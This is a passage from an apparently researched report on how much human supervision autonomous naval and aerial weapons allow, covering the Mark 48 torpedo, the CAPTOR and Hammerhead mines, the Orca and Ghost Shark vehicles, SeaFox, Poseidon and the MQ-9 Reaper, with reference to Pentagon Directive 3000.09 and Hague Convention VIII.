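After launch, the wire unreels from both the torpedo and the submarine, so neither has to drag it through the water. It carries updates about the target's motion to the torpedo and sends data back, according to Naval Sea Systems Command's brochure *MK 48 In-Service Support Equipment*. This data lets the submarine follow the torpedo's course, speed and depth, as Nuclear Companion's *Mark 48 Torpedo* explains. The naval history site The Tides of History (2024) says one reason for the wire is that the submarine's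 passive sonar is better than the torpedo's, so the crew can use it to track the target and steer the torpedo towards it. If the torpedo misses, the crew can send it a new plan of attack.

The torpedo's own sonar takes over close to the target. Its software filters out echoes and noises that don't resemble a target, ranks the rest, and pursues what it classifies as real. The ranking matters most when other ships are nearby, such as when a tanker passes behind a frigate. The crew can correct a mistake only if they can see it in the data coming back along the wire.

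A human is therefore in the loop until launch and on the loop as long as the wire lasts. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the torpedo needs a second approval before it homes.

### Why guidance after launch matters

At 50 knots (93 km/h), a torpedo takes nearly 10 minutes to cover 15 km, and a target moving at 20 knots can travel about 6 km in that time. If nobody knows which way the target turned, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square km. But if the crew sends a new position when the torpedo has 3 km left to run, the target has less than two minutes to move, and the circle shrinks to about 4.5 square km.

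The 50-knot speed is an assumption, because the real speed is secret. The Royal Australian Navy, which uses the same torpedo, publishes a speed of only 52 km/h and a range of 8 km. A torpedo that slow could not catch a fast nuclear submarine, so the true speed is almost certainly higher. The published figures give much the same result, with a run of about nine minutes in which a 20-knot target moves 5.7 km.

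Earlier torpedoes were slower still. The Mark 37, the standard American submarine-launched weapon against other submarines in the 1960s, could run about 21 km at 17 knots, according to the reference site NavWeaps. That run would have taken 41 minutes. The Navy had both wire-guided versions and versions that homed by sonar alone.

A wire suits torpedo guidance because radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound signals are slow and may alert the target. An enemy also can't jam a wire from a distance. Navies have kept the wire mainly because it makes a hit more likely, and human supervision is a by-product. This is a more reliable basis for supervision than a rule, because a crew that gives up the wire is also less likely to hit its target.

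But crews have reasons to give up the wire. A submarine can't manoeuvre freely without risking the wire, and it can't reload the tube while the wire runs out of it. If the target fires back, the captain may cut the wire and turn away, leaving the torpedo unsupervised just as the encounter becomes confused.

### After the wire breaks

If a Mark 48 loses its guidance wire, it switches to "fully autonomous homing", according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025). Nobody can then call it back, and it searches as programmed, attacks what it finds and, if it misses, can turn around and try again several times.

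Each new attempt makes it less certain that the torpedo will hit the target the crew chose. Suppose a torpedo misses a frigate, loses contact and starts searching again. The frigate has moved away, and the loudest thing nearby may now be another ship. The crew might notice the change if the guidance wire is intact; otherwise, whether the torpedo attacks that ship depends on its presets and software.

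Crews may also fire before they know much about the target's position. The Navy brochure advertises an "instant attack with minimal target solution", made possible by the wire and by the torpedo's active sonar, which sends out pulses and detects the echoes. A submarine crew that has just discovered an enemy close by can shoot first and correct the aim later. If the wire breaks before the correction, the torpedo searches on the basis of a rough guess and closely resembles the early anti-ship Tomahawk, Work's example of a "bounded search" weapon.

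It is hard to judge from outside how well the software would choose a target. The published results don't show how often the torpedo picks the wrong ship. The Navy held 18 exercise firings in fiscal 2024 to evaluate an urgent software update, but DOT&E considers the quality of future tests to be limited by how well the stand-ins imitate enemy submarines and decoys. Better imitations of decoys should be available for tests in fiscal 2028. DOT&E also reports that the torpedo is "not survivable" against cyber-attack, with the details classified.

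The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* found that a software update had improved supervision more directly. It simplified the presets and the updates that operators send after launch, and its safety features were easier to understand. The Navy also found some of the new features less useful than the old ones and changed its guidance to crews. A better control screen may improve supervision as much as a better guidance wire, because the crew has only minutes to understand what the torpedo is doing.

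### Torpedoes dropped from aircraft

Airplanes and helicopters use lighter torpedoes with no guidance wire, such as the American Mark 46 and Mark 54. The crew locates a submarine, often with floating sonar devices called sonobuoys, and drops the torpedo near it. The torpedo then swims in a set pattern until its sonar finds something to attack. *Mark 60 CAPTOR*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists "snake or circle search" for the Mark 46 inside that mine. A snake search weaves along a course, while a circle search covers the water around one spot.

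Dropping the torpedo is the last human decision. The attack stays narrow because the torpedo has only a short distance to travel. A torpedo that enters the water 1 km from a submarine and travels at 40 knots needs about 49 seconds to reach it, and a 20-knot submarine moves only 500 metres in that time. The crew can't update the torpedo, but its information from the time of the drop is still fairly current. If the torpedo doesn't find the submarine at once and keeps searching, that information goes out of date.

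Without an operator to guide it, the Mark 54 relies on its software to track and classify targets, which a submarine's crew can do for a Mark 48 while its guidance wire is intact. Northrop Grumman received a $233 million contract in January 2026 for the newest version, the Mark 54 Mod 2, and The Aviationist (2026) reports that it has improved target tracking and classification.

### Torpedoes that turned back

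Torpedoes began to steer themselves towards targets in 1943, when Germany introduced torpedoes that homed on the propeller noise of Allied ships and the United States introduced an air-dropped one that homed on submarines. A homing torpedo could endanger the submarine that fired it. If it lost its target, it searched for another sound, and the nearest might come from that submarine, so German crews had orders to dive deep and go quiet after firing.

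Torpedoes without homing sonar could also come back. A gyroscope was supposed to hold them on a straight course, but if it failed or the rudder jammed, the torpedo ran in a circle. The best-known cases are two American submarines, Tullibee in March 1944 and Tang that October. Tullibee had one survivor and Tang nine, and their accounts are the main evidence that each submarine was sunk by its own torpedo. Neither crew could stop a torpedo after firing it.

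Engineers responded with automatic limits. One is an arming distance, which a torpedo must travel before its warhead can explode. According to its brochure, the Mark 48 must also reach a certain speed, pass a set point and acquire a target before the firing signal can work. Another common safeguard shuts a torpedo down if it turns too far back towards its launch point. When a torpedo is hunting a submarine, depth limits can keep it below the hulls of ships. A torpedo carrying a live warhead normally sinks when its fuel runs out.

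These limits replace part of a supervisor's work, and they function without a wire or an alert crew. But most of them protect the submarine that fired the torpedo. A depth limit also protects a passing ferry when the target is a submarine far below. To hit a surface ship, though, the torpedo has to rise to a depth where it could also hit the ferry, so the limit no longer protects the ferry.

Human control on the spot did not guarantee safety in the same war. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Sacrifices*, an American destroyer escort almost certainly sank the American submarine Seawolf. The escort's crew had sonar and the authority to hold fire, but misjudged what was underneath them.

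### CAPTOR: a torpedo that waited

CAPTOR is short for "encapsulated torpedo". Aircraft or submarines laid these mines in barriers across deep water. Each had an anchor, a Mark 46 torpedo, and a container with what the weapons database Military Periscope calls a "threat analyzer and acoustic signature library". The container floated upright at a preset depth and monitored sounds. When it recognised a submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the submarine with its own sonar.

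CAPTOR's target profile was its signature library. According to a page from the VP-4 Association, a group connected with a US Navy patrol squadron, the mine could distinguish ships from submarines by sound, and its torpedo attacked only submerged targets. This spared merchant ships, which most older mines could not do. It is less clear how well the library could distinguish one navy's submarines from another's. A force that laid CAPTORs therefore had to keep its own submarines away and hope that neutral ones stayed away too.

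The wiki gives CAPTOR an effective range of 8,000 yards (7.3 km), so one mine can cover roughly 168 square km. That is somewhat more than the 113 square km in the Mark 48 example, but the difference in time matters more. The Mark 48's uncertainty builds up over ten minutes, during which the crew can correct it, while a commander who laid a CAPTOR approved an attack on any submarine that came within range for as long as the mine worked.

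Suppose an aircraft lays CAPTORs across a strait in March and the two sides agree to a ceasefire in June. An enemy submarine going home through the strait in July makes the same noise as it did in March. With its sensors and software working properly, a mine identifies the submarine and releases its torpedo, even though the ceasefire has removed the reason for the attack.

Arkin's claim that a human is still in charge of such weapons is strongest when people lay the mines. They choose the place, the depth and the type of target, and this can be a careful decision in a stretch of ocean that only enemy submarines use. Commanders remain responsible afterwards, since they can send people to sweep the mines, but they do not control the individual attack because nobody knows when it will happen.

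### Hammerhead

The Navy has retired CAPTOR and is building a successor, Hammerhead. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* reports that it will carry a Mark 54 torpedo modified for underwater launch and cover a larger area. Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026) reports that the Navy ordered another $21.5 million of work in March 2026, due in January 2027, on top of a $92.9 million contract from 2022. According to a Navy notice described in Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines*, the fleet needs more of the mines from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

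The difference most relevant to supervision is that Hammerhead can communicate. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* lists communications among its improvements over CAPTOR, along with modern sensors and "machine autonomy". The Navy has not said publicly what the communications are for. They might let somebody switch the mine on when a war starts and off when it ends, so that it would not attack a submarine returning home after the war. While switched on, the mine would still attack without a person approving each target.

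Human approval of each attack would be harder to arrange but might be possible. A submarine moving at 10 knots would take about 47 minutes to cross the full width of a circle with a radius of 7.3 km, CAPTOR's reach. Even if Hammerhead detected the submarine late, there might be several minutes to ask for permission. Communication is the greater obstacle, because a mine in deep water would have to send a message and receive an answer without revealing itself. Its designers would also have to decide whether it should attack or let the submarine pass if no answer came.

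### What the Pentagon's directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 excludes munitions that an operator steers by wire, which are the most supervised weapons in this section, and mines, which are the least supervised. It does not exclude the air-dropped torpedo, which falls between the two. Like a missile that locks on in flight, the torpedo counts as semi-autonomous if its sonar is likely to find only the submarine that the crew selected.

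The Department of Defense directive leaves out wire-guided weapons, which makes sense as long as a person is guiding them. The Mark 48 is a harder case because it ranks targets itself and continues alone if the wire breaks. The directive also covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which seems to describe the Mark 48 without its wire. Whether the directive covers the torpedo matters little for a deliberate shot at one identified ship, because the torpedo would then count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review anyway. It would matter more if a software update let the torpedo search a wide area for targets that no crew had identified.

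The Navy may soon make it harder for people to steer the Mark 48 through its wire. It is developing Liberator, a launcher in a container that would let uncrewed surface vessels and small warships fire the torpedo, with $50 million in the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Pairs Heavyweight Torpedo with USV in a New Program Effort*. On an uncrewed vessel, nobody would be aboard at the other end of the wire. A distant operator could steer the torpedo only through a second link to the vessel, probably by radio or satellite, which an enemy could jam.

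The exclusion of mines has larger consequences. If the Navy put Hammerhead's sensors and torpedo on an uncrewed boat that hunted submarines by itself, the boat would probably need senior review as an autonomous weapon. When the Navy anchors the same equipment and calls it a mine, the directive doesn't apply. The exclusion has some justification, since a mine's fixed position narrows what it can attack and mines have their own, much older body of law. But months may pass before a mine attacks, and the older law has large gaps.

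### The Hague rules of 1907

Hague Convention VIII dates from October 1907 and came into force in January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its text, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bans torpedoes that "do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". A spent torpedo that floats with a live warhead is in effect a drifting mine. A very strict reading would forbid a Mark 48 from turning round to attack again after a miss. The more sensible reading is that the attack ends when the torpedo stops running, and it must be harmless from then on.

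The rules for mines depend on whether they are anchored. An unanchored contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. This is an early rule about what must happen when an operator loses control of a weapon. The Mark 48, by contrast, stays armed when its wire breaks.

An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The convention sets no deadline for mines that stay anchored, but states must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. They may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove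 its own mines.

The convention applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention's rules on mines also cover only contact mines, not mines like CAPTOR that react to sound. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. The convention's ban on torpedoes that stay dangerous after a miss is not limited to those fired from ships, so where the convention applies, the ban should also cover a torpedo released by a mine.

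Announcing a minefield also defeats the purpose of laying it secretly. According to Military Periscope, Hammerhead is built to be laid secretly by the Orca, an uncrewed submarine. Because the convention allows for military needs, a navy has considerable freedom to delay its announcement. A mine that attacks only submerged targets poses little danger to merchant ships if it classifies targets correctly. The crew of a neutral submarine would be in more danger, because they would have no warning and no way to identify themselves to the mine as neutral.

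### The five questions

The answers for Hammerhead are provisional, because the Navy has published so little about its communications.

| Question | Mark 48 | Air-dropped torpedo | CAPTOR | Hammerhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | Usually one ship or submarine; more loosely in a hurried shot | Usually one submarine near the drop point | Any submerged submarine that matches the signature library | Submarines that its software classifies as hostile; details secret |
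| When is the last human decision? | During the run while the wire works; otherwise at launch or at the last command before the wire broke | At the drop | When people laid the mine, perhaps months earlier | At laying, or later if people use its communications |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | The crew can steer it away while the wire works; nobody can after that | No | No | Not publicly known |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | Up to several minutes, longer if it attacks again, within the range left in its fuel | Minutes, around the drop point | Months of waiting, then a torpedo attack within about 7 km | A long wait, then a torpedo attack over a larger area than CAPTOR's |
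| What makes it stop by itself? | Impact, a safety limit or lack of fuel; losing the wire does not | Impact, a safety limit or lack of fuel | The end of its working life, or the release of its only torpedo | Not publicly known, apart from the limits on the torpedo itself |

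## Unmanned underwater vehicles: the Orca and mine-disposal robots

An unmanned underwater vehicle is a robot submarine. The smallest weigh less than a person and look for mines. The largest are about as long as a railway carriage and can travel thousands of kilometres. If a cable connects the vehicle to a ship, an operator can watch through its camera throughout the mission. Without a cable, the vehicle is out of contact for most of the mission, because seawater blocks nearly every signal an operator could use.

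### Why nobody can watch from a distance

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves quickly. Lower frequencies reach deeper but carry less information. Very low frequency radio penetrates about 20 metres and can carry slow text but not speech, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021). Navies use huge aerials on land to send orders with it to submerged submarines. A robot has no room for such an aerial, so it could receive an order this way but not answer it.

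Light can carry gigabits a second underwater, but only over tens of metres (*Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization*, 2018). *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) describes sound as the only wireless option beyond about 100 metres.

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes nearly 7 seconds to cover 10 km, and a reply takes as long. Sound also carries little data. *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (2022) gives rates of 1.5 to 50 kilobits a second over half a kilometre, and 0.6 to 3 kilobits a second over 28 to 120 km. A one-megabyte picture takes about 27 minutes to arrive at 5 kilobits a second, and about 3 hours and 42 minutes at 0.6.

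A short order is much easier to send. Twenty letters are about 160 bits, which even the slower link can transmit in under a third of a second, plus the travel time. A distant operator might therefore be able to order a vehicle to stop, but would have trouble learning enough about its situation to decide whether to do so.

Engineers can shrink the picture to a 10-kilobyte thumbnail, which takes only 16 seconds to send at 5 kilobits a second. A line of text that gives the software's classification of an object takes less than a second. But the more the vehicle condenses its sensor data, the more the operator has to rely on the software's interpretation. Sound signals can also reveal the vehicle's position to an enemy, so a navy has a reason to keep it silent on secret missions.

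A cable avoids these problems, as the Mark 48's wire does, but it limits how far the vehicle can go. Continuous supervision is impractical on long voyages, so navies have to decide beforehand what the vehicle may do alone.

### The Orca

The Orca is the US Navy's largest underwater robot, about 26 metres long with its payload section. Boeing developed it from an earlier vehicle, the Echo Voyager, and the Navy ordered five in 2019. It runs on batteries underwater and surfaces to recharge them with a diesel generator, which needs air.

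Before a mission, planners ashore set the route, the depths, the areas to avoid and the task at the end. The Orca then leaves from a pier, without a mother ship. Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater, so the vehicle estimates its position from its own movements, much as a Tomahawk does, and uses sonar to measure its speed over the seabed. Another sonar detects obstacles ahead, and the software steers around them and returns to the route without an operator's approval.

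People can contact the Orca when it surfaces. Boeing says the Echo Voyager can travel about 280 km on one battery charge at around 3 knots (5.6 km/h), which takes about 50 hours. If the Orca is similar, it has to surface roughly every two days, and it can then use satellites to correct its estimate of its position and can exchange messages.

The Orca is out of contact for most of every mission, whereas an aircraft loses its link only when something goes wrong. The Orca's planners therefore have to decide what it should do if it surfaces at an agreed time and receives no message. Suppose it checks for orders 40 km from where it is to lay mines. It could continue only if it receives permission, which keeps a human in the loop, or continue unless it receives a cancellation, which is closer to "on the loop". At 3 knots, the last 40 km take about seven hours, so under either rule the last human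 decision comes that long before it lays the first mine. The Navy has not published which rule it uses.

The Navy first intended the Orca to lay mines, particularly the Hammerhead. People choose the minefield's location, and the Orca uses its navigation system to find it and release the mines there. The mine, rather than the Orca, later selects a ship or submarine to attack.

The Orca's navigation still affects who its mines endanger. If its estimated position drifted by half a per cent of the distance travelled, it would be 1.4 km off course after 280 km. That might not matter in the open ocean, but if planners had left only 1 km between the minefield and a shipping channel, some of the mines could end up in the channel. A satellite fix shortly before laying the mines would reduce the error, but somebody might notice the antenna.

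Boeing was supposed to deliver the first Orca in December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the project was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate. The Navy received the first Orca, a test vehicle, in December 2023. *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*, published by the Croatian broadcaster N1 in October 2026, lists the Orca among uncrewed submarines in development or production around the world. Hammerhead is also unfinished, so the clearest example of one machine secretly laying another is still only planned.

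### Australia's Ghost Shark

Australia's Ghost Shark has a similar role but was delivered much faster. Anduril developed it with the Royal Australian Navy and government scientists. The minister for defence industry, Pat Conroy, presented the first prototype in April 2024 and said it was a year early, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024). He expected the first production vehicle by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the government signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion, announced in the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). N1 reports that the first vehicle arrived in January 2026, weeks later than Conroy had expected. The government keeps the exact number secret but says the first order is for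 dozens of vehicles.

Much of what outsiders know about how the Ghost Shark might operate is informed guesswork. The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* (2025), an analysis from an Australian think tank, puts the vehicle at under 12 metres long, with a range of at least 3,200 km and a likely cruising speed of 3 or 4 knots. At that speed, the full distance takes about three weeks. The Ghost Shark is all-electric and has no generator, so unlike the Orca it does not need to come up for air and might go longer without contact.

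The Strategist expects the Ghost Shark to recognise vessels by their sound and decide whether to rise and report them by radio. A patrol aircraft might then attack. People would still make the decision to attack, but software would decide whether they heard about a possible target. If the software mistook an enemy submarine for a fishing boat, the Ghost Shark would stay down and nobody would learn of the submarine. This mistake is less dangerous than a wrong attack, but it would be hard to detect afterwards.

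The Strategist also suggests that a navy could send Ghost Sharks out before a war to wait on the seabed for instructions. People could then decide at the last moment whether to lay mines, if the instructions could reach the vehicle. On a deep seabed, that would probably require a sound transmitter fairly close by. Participants in the exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024 tested a network to link different uncrewed systems, according to TWZ's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater*. A radio network of this kind can reach the vehicle only when an antenna is above the surface.

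When Australia named the Ghost Shark in 2022, Popular Science's *Australia’s stealthy military drone sub will be called Ghost Shark* pointed out that a robot that only found targets for other weapons would avoid the hardest questions about machines making lethal decisions. Australia has since chosen to arm it. CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* reports that Conroy announced three approved payloads on 19 October 2026: up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Anduril's Altius aerial drones. Anduril's David Goodrich told reporters that the Ghost Shark would lay mines autonomously, accurately and safely.

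N1 reports that each Altius drone can carry four kilograms of explosive and attack enemy vessels. Anduril says operators made the final decision in earlier uses. An operator could do the same thousands of kilometres from Australia only if the drones had a satellite link, or a friendly ship or aircraft to relay their pictures. Otherwise, somebody would have to approve the targets before launch or let the swarm choose them. It is not publicly clear which of these Australia intends.

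### Mine-disposal robots

Navies keep much closer control over the robots that destroy mines. A fibre-optic cable connects the SeaFox, from the German company Atlas Elektronik, to its operator. The SeaFox is 1.31 metres long and weighs 43 kg, and Naval Technology lists its maximum endurance as 100 minutes.

When a ship's sonar detects something that may be a mine, the crew sends an unarmed SeaFox, which finds the object again with its own sonar and inspects it with a camera. Marine Technology News' *SeaFox Makes Minehunting a Breeze* (2013) describes live data travelling through the fibre to a display in the ship's combat information centre. The crew compares these data with the ship's sonar picture to make sure that both show the same object. The whole check takes 10 to 12 minutes. If they recognise a mine, they can prepare an armed SeaFox. The operator steers it to the mine and fires the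 charge, which destroys both the mine and the vehicle.

Atlas Elektronik's *Mine Identification and Disposal System SeaFox* calls the vehicle's method "semi-autonomous" disposal. The software helps the vehicle reach the object and find it on sonar, while a person confirms what it is and decides whether to destroy it. If firing requires a command through the fibre, a break in the fibre should stop the attack, whereas a Mark 48 torpedo would keep searching after its wire broke.

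Human control is easy to keep here because a moored or bottom mine stays where it is, so an operator who is unsure can take another look. But checking fifty suspicious sonar contacts at 10 to 12 minutes each takes more than eight hours, which gives navies a strong incentive to let software sort the contacts first. The worst error would then be for the software to dismiss a mine as a rock. No camera would visit it, and the first ship through the cleared channel might hit it. Requiring a person to fire the charge would not prevent this.

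Newer systems move the operator further away. Shephard Media's *SeaFox takes part in US Navy Fleet Experiment* describes a test in which one uncrewed boat found mine-like objects and a second launched the SeaFox to inspect them and simulate their destruction. Because the SeaFox's fibre runs to an uncrewed boat, the operator also depends on that boat's link. Janes reports a similar arrangement for a newer system whose command centre can be on a ship or ashore. Its underwater vehicle nails charges to up to three mines and retreats before they explode. The Royal Navy (2026) has put a comparable robot aboard the support ship Lyme Bay, with a separate system for firing the charges from a safe distance. Its divers use the robot so that they don't have to approach the mine themselves.

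The Orca is therefore far more autonomous than the SeaFox in how it moves, but neither chooses whom to attack. Movement is easier to automate because, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, autonomy works when developers can state a task as a mathematical problem and can map or model the surroundings in advance. Travelling to a given point in open water without hitting anything comes close to meeting both conditions. Attacking only enemy submarines, and only while the war lasts, doesn't meet them, because whether to attack depends partly on events that the vehicle's sensors can't detect.

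### Poseidon: a nuclear weapon that may travel for days

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin revealed it in 2018. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had then powered it for "a certain duration" (translation quoted in Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*).

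No one had independently verified the test when TWZ published *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). An analyst had noticed six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya, where Russia has often tested weapons, but their presence does not show that the reactor ran or how anyone controlled the vehicle. TWZ says there are almost no firm details of its performance.

Poseidon may not select its own target, although it is often called an "autonomous torpedo". Its presumed mission is to destroy coastal sites, which don't move, so a stored route would be enough, as it is for a land-attack Tomahawk. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) quotes the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who expects Poseidon's route planning to be simple and fairly direct because that makes it more reliable. This seems more plausible than a nuclear weapon that improvises its route.

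The more serious question is whether a Poseidon can be recalled. TWZ gives an estimated range of 6,200 miles, or about 10,000 km. Travelling that far would take 54 hours at 100 knots, which may well be an exaggerated speed, and four and a half days at 50 knots. A ballistic missile can't be recalled, but it arrives in about half an hour. A Poseidon, like a CAPTOR, could therefore attack after a ceasefire, and Russia has not said publicly whether anyone could stop it.

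TWZ also raises the possibility that Poseidon could cruise for very long periods before attacking. Somebody would then have to send it an attack order, or it would have to follow a timetable or other rule chosen before launch. Sending an order would require a reliable underwater link, while relying on a preset rule would make a late attack even more likely. There is no public evidence that Russia has built either arrangement.

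### The explosion at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, an explosion damaged a pier next to a Russian submarine in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said its underwater drone, Sub Sea Baby, had hit the submarine and put it out of action. Russia denied any damage to its ships or crews. If the Ukrainian account is right, this may be the first successful attack on a ship by an uncrewed underwater vehicle other than a torpedo. Torpedoes, which are also uncrewed, have sunk ships since the nineteenth century.

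The explosion is well established, since the SBU published video of it and satellite pictures show that a large piece of the pier had gone. The damage to the submarine is disputed. TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) reports an estimate that the blast was less than 65 feet from the visible part of the stern, and that the submarine might be sitting lower in the water. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) argues that the pictures favour Russia's account without proving it. The Insider, citing Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that the submarine was still in the same place on 19 January 2026, five weeks after the attack. It might have stayed there because it was damaged, or because the navy mainly uses it to launch missiles from port.

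The explosion is better established than the weapon that caused it. TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) could not independently verify that an underwater drone caused the explosion, though the SBU confirmed this to the site directly. TWZ's later article treats the satellite pictures as confirmation. The pictures fit the claim, but the damage to the pier visible in them isn't enough to identify the weapon.

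There is almost no public information about how the drone was controlled, including whether a person steered it. The SBU has since claimed, in *New details of unique special operation*, that it first destroyed the only Russian aircraft in the Black Sea area able to detect the drone on its approach, which may explain how the drone got through.

The available evidence doesn't establish whether the attack was autonomous or remotely controlled. Because the submarine was at a pier, planners could have given the drone a fixed destination, so that it didn't need to recognise anything. The drone could instead have raised an antenna so that an operator could steer it through the harbour, or used its own sensors to pick out the submarine at the end of its approach. Somebody filmed the explosion from nearby on land, so a person may have been watching the attack, but that person may not have been able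 to stop the drone.

### Drones on the surface

Surface drones can keep an antenna above the water, which makes supervision much easier. Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby (a boat, not the similarly named underwater drone) can send video to a distant operator by satellite. The Washington Times (2025) describes Ukraine's naval drones as remote-controlled vessels that resemble speedboats without seats. An operator with a clear picture can choose a ship, change course or call off the attack seconds before impact. But jamming can break the link, as it does with aerial drones, which gives designers a reason to let software finish the attack. The U.S. Navy is developing autonomy for its own small boats, along with standard enclosures for their communications and computing equipment.

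### The five questions

For the minelayers, the answers below concern the voyage and the release of the mines, not the mines' later attacks.

| Question | Orca or Ghost Shark laying mines | SeaFox | Poseidon | Drone at Novorossiysk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | A place to lay mines; the mine later selects what to attack | One object that a person has seen on camera | Probably a fixed coastal site | The SBU says one submarine; the instructions to the drone are unknown |
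| When is the last human decision? | Before departure, or at the last contact before laying | When the operator fires the charge | At launch, as far as outsiders can tell | Unknown |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | People can cancel the laying if a message gets through | Yes, until the operator fires | Not publicly known | Unknown |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | Possibly days or weeks, over hundreds or thousands of kilometres | Very briefly, near an object that sonar has already found | Possibly days, over thousands of kilometres | Unknown |
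| What makes it stop by itself? | Not published in detail; the end of the mission or a programmed rule | Low battery; probably also a broken fibre | Not publicly known | Unknown |

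## Remotely piloted aircraft: the Reaper and its more autonomous successors

Radio travels easily through air, so an aircraft can send its operators continuous video, which an underwater vehicle cannot. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American propeller aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, relies on this. Its pilot may sit in Nevada while the aircraft circles over another continent, and it releases a weapon only on the crew's command. The US Air Force has used it since 2007, mainly to gather intelligence and secondarily to attack.

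Newer uncrewed jets fly themselves beside crewed fighters, while a person tells them what to do. The Air Force wants a single fighter pilot to direct more than one of these jets.

### The people behind one aircraft

The Reaper has a basic crew of two, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and the sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. An intelligence specialist usually works with them.

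Many other people watch the video or act on it. In Afghanistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), analysts at other bases studied the video, and an air controller with the troops passed messages between the drone crew and the ground commander. Officers in command posts went through long checklists before authorising an attack.

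Two crews normally share a flight. A crew at an airfield near the war handles take-off and landing by direct radio, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The work is split partly because of the satellite delay. Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* states that a command takes 1.2 seconds to reach the aircraft by satellite. If the video takes as long to come back, the crew's response takes effect at least 2.4 seconds after the event that prompted it. A truck moving at 50 km/h covers about 33 metres in 2.4 seconds.

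The crew can tolerate this when following a truck, because the camera can lock onto a moving object and follow it automatically. Landing is harder, since a gust may push the aircraft off course before the pilot sees it move. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, says on its page *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* that the version the Air Force has bought since 2013 can take off and land automatically.

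### When the link fails

Before take-off, the crew of an aircraft like the Reaper loads a route for it to fly if it loses contact, and they can change the route during the mission. If no signal arrives for a set time, the aircraft leaves its task and follows that route. It might climb, fly to an empty area and circle while the crew tries to reconnect. If the crew can't, the aircraft heads for a place where a local crew can reach it by direct radio. The Air Force publishes few details of these settings, and they vary with the mission.

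A Reaper that loses its link does not start an attack, because nobody can give the command to fire, whereas a Mark 48 torpedo can still attack after losing its wire. But if a Reaper's missile is already in the air when the link fails, the aircraft's automatic tracker may keep its laser on the target even though the crew can no longer move the laser.

The programmed route can also fail. In September 2009 a Reaper's crew lost control of the aircraft, and an American fighter shot it down over northern Afghanistan as it flew towards the border.

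### From a suspicious truck to a missile

The steps before an attack depend on the war and the rules in force. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, describes the steps for American troops in Afghanistan in 2010. The ground commander had to decide whether the target was a legitimate military target under the rules of engagement and a directive meant to limit civilian deaths. He then told the air controller to send the aircraft a standard attack briefing and clear it to fire. Attacks on named insurgent leaders also needed clearance from the air operations centre in Qatar.

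Once the crew has clearance, the pilot fires and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target. A laser-guided Hellfire missile steers towards the reflected light. From several kilometres away it may take 20 or 30 seconds to arrive, and if a child runs into the road, the sensor operator can move the laser to an empty field and the missile will follow. Few weapons let their operators call off a strike this late, although the satellite delay means the crew cannot redirect the missile in the last two or three seconds.

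Software keeps the aircraft level, flies it along a route, holds the camera on a vehicle and, on newer Reapers, lands it. The missile steers itself. People identify the vehicle, judge whether an attack is lawful and decide whether to fire. No published account describes a Reaper doing any of these three things by itself.

### The Uruzgan strike

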